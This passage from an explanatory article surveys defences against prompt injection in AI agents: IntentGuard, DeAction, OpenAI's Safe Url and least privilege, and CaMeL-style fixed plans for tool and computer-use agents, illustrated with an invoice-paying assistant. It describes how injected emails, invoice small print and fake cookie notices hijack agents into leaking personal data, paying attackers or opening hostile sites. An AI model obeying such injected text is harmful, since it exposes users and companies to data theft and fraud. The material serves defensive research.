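The method depends on the model listing every instruction it follows. In one set of attacks, the model followed 10.9% of all the instructions in the tests, including users' own, without listing them. Jia and colleagues found a similar limit in their replay experiments, where weaker models often failed to predict a hijack from an agent's reasoning.

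IntentGuard also treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious. If the accounts assistant listed "pay within 30 days" among its instructions, IntentGuard would ask the clerk about the payment terms or hide them. Kang and colleagues say the user should mark a source as trusted when its instructions are needed. This doesn't work well for an invoice, where legitimate payment terms and an injection can be on the same page.

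IntentGuard doesn't yet cover images because the comparison in its second step needs text. Kang and colleagues suggest that a version that traced instructions to tokens, including visual ones, could cover them. To use IntentGuard, a developer also needs control over the model's reasoning, which is easier to get with an open model than with a commercial one that hides it.

DeAction works with screenshots because it checks each proposed click or keystroke against the user's task. In AdaptiveVPI, it was better at blocking permission requests than at blocking attempts to type into a login form. It raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs on browser agents, but in only 5 of 60 on computer-use agents.

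### Assuming that some attacks will succeed

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that developers should limit the damage from attacks they fail to stop. It said the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. In one example from 2025, an email about a company restructuring contained instructions for ChatGPT to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for detailed research on the day's emails.

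Filters usually miss attacks that look like ordinary business requests, because they have to detect that the request is false, often with no information about the business. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it sets refund limits the worker can't exceed.

One way to limit what an AI agent can do is least privilege, which means giving it only the access its task needs. An assistant that only checks invoices doesn't need permission to send email. Another way is to ask the user before a risky action. OpenAI's Safe Url system is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

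These limits apply to the action, so they work the same whether the injected instruction came from text or a picture. A check like Safe Url could stop the accounts assistant from sending last year's invoices to a stranger, but it would not necessarily stop a payment to the wrong account, which needs its own check.

The main objection to tight limits is that they make an agent much less useful. If an agent handles 200 invoices a day and a clerk has to approve every payment, the clerk must either check 200 payments or start approving them without looking. Requiring approval only for unusual payments saves time, but the company has to define "unusual" in a way an attacker can't easily get around.

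### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

A stricter approach is to decide the agent's actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two models. The planner chooses actions from the user's request alone, and the reader processes outside content but cannot choose actions.

In the accounts office, it could work like this:

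1. The clerk asks the assistant to check the supplier's latest invoice against the order and pay it.
2. The planner writes a short program. It fetches the invoice, asks the reader for the order number, amount and account, looks up the order, and pays if the amounts match. Otherwise, it alerts the clerk.
3. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
4. The reader looks at the invoice and returns the three values.
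5. The software compares the amount with the order and makes the payment.

Suppose the small print contains a request for copies of last year's invoices. Even if the reader treats the request as genuine, it can only return values for the program to use. The program has no line that searches for old invoices or sends them, and the request never reaches the planner, so the planner can't add one in response. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, and it would work just as well if the request were in a picture.

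Planning the steps in advance does not stop false data. If the small print causes the reader to return the attacker's account number, the program will run every step in the planned order and still pay the attacker.

Control-flow integrity means protection against added or reordered actions. It doesn't protect the values those actions use, so CaMeL also has rules about where data may go. For example, a rule could block payments to any account that isn't in the company's supplier records. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, and the rules can't cover everything. Kang and colleagues point out that such systems do little against false information or a phishing link in a summary, because the user asked for a summary.

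*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting, sandwiching or filtering the available tools, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. The loss is greater when outside content is supposed to determine the actions. For example, the planner can't plan tasks listed in an email because it isn't allowed to read the email.

### Planning for an unseen screen

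Computer-use agents fit this design badly because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. An instruction to send an email has a clear meaning in advance, but a click at a certain point could log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is there. The planner has no information about whether a browser is already open or a cookie notice will cover the page.

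In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by having the planner write instructions for many possible screens. The reader first describes the screen. The plan then checks a prediction, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and follows the branch that matches the answer. The reader can also supply the coordinates of a button, but the planner never sees the screen.

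Plans for computer use are much longer than those for ordinary tools. A typical AgentDojo plan had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while a computer-use plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of each computer-use plan consisted of alternatives that went unused in a given run.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They tested it on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen. The system completed 57% of these tasks when any of five separate plans could count as a success, but 28% with a single plan, which is closer to what a user would get. Trying several plans is reasonable for changing a font, but not for making a payment, because each attempt could send money.

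The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, a moderate increase. In a related design called Fides, the planner chooses one action at a time without access to the outside content. Fides had similar success rates but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because the planner had to process the whole history again at every step.

Better planners would probably narrow the gap in usefulness. When Foerster and colleagues changed the model that operated the screen, the success rate over five plans changed by only about 3 percentage points on one set of tasks, but the choice of planner made a large difference. The planners they tested all date from 2025, so newer models might do much better.

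False data remains a problem, and it is harder to control on a screen. Many plans include a step to find and close a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the reader returned the location of the fake notice's button. The software clicked the button, as planned, and opened the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker steers the agent through choices already in the plan.

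Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the fake notice in one type of advertisement but not another. A second model that checked the reader's answer struggled to block fake notices without also blocking too many real ones, and a computed pattern in an advertisement got past it even at a very strict setting. The second model raised the total token cost to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

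The fixed plan still makes attacks harder. The attacker can only use actions that the planner included, and a plan to look up a delivery date, for example, has no step that transfers money. Foerster and colleagues expect that misusing a plan that includes a transfer would usually require fooling the reader several times in a coordinated way. They left out CaMeL's rules about data because a rule about a click is of little use unless the software can determine what the click will do.

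### The accounts assistant with limits

Paying invoices suits a fixed plan better than most office work because the steps are nearly the same each time. The company could give no tools to the model that reads the invoices, let the assistant pay only accounts in the company's supplier records, and require a clerk to phone the supplier before changing those records. The plan would then have no step for carrying out an injected request for last year's invoices, and a payment to a false account number would be rejected.

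A supplier that really had changed banks would have to wait for the phone call. An invoice that combined two orders or deducted an earlier refund might not match any branch of the plan, so a clerk would have to handle it. Protecting payments justifies these delays, but they would make the assistant less attractive to a company whose invoices are often irregular.

If some suppliers publish invoices only on their own websites, a separate computer-use agent could download them. It would need those suppliers' passwords but no access to email or payments. An attacker might still steal a password with a fake sign-in notice, so the company would want the software to release each password only to its supplier's web address.
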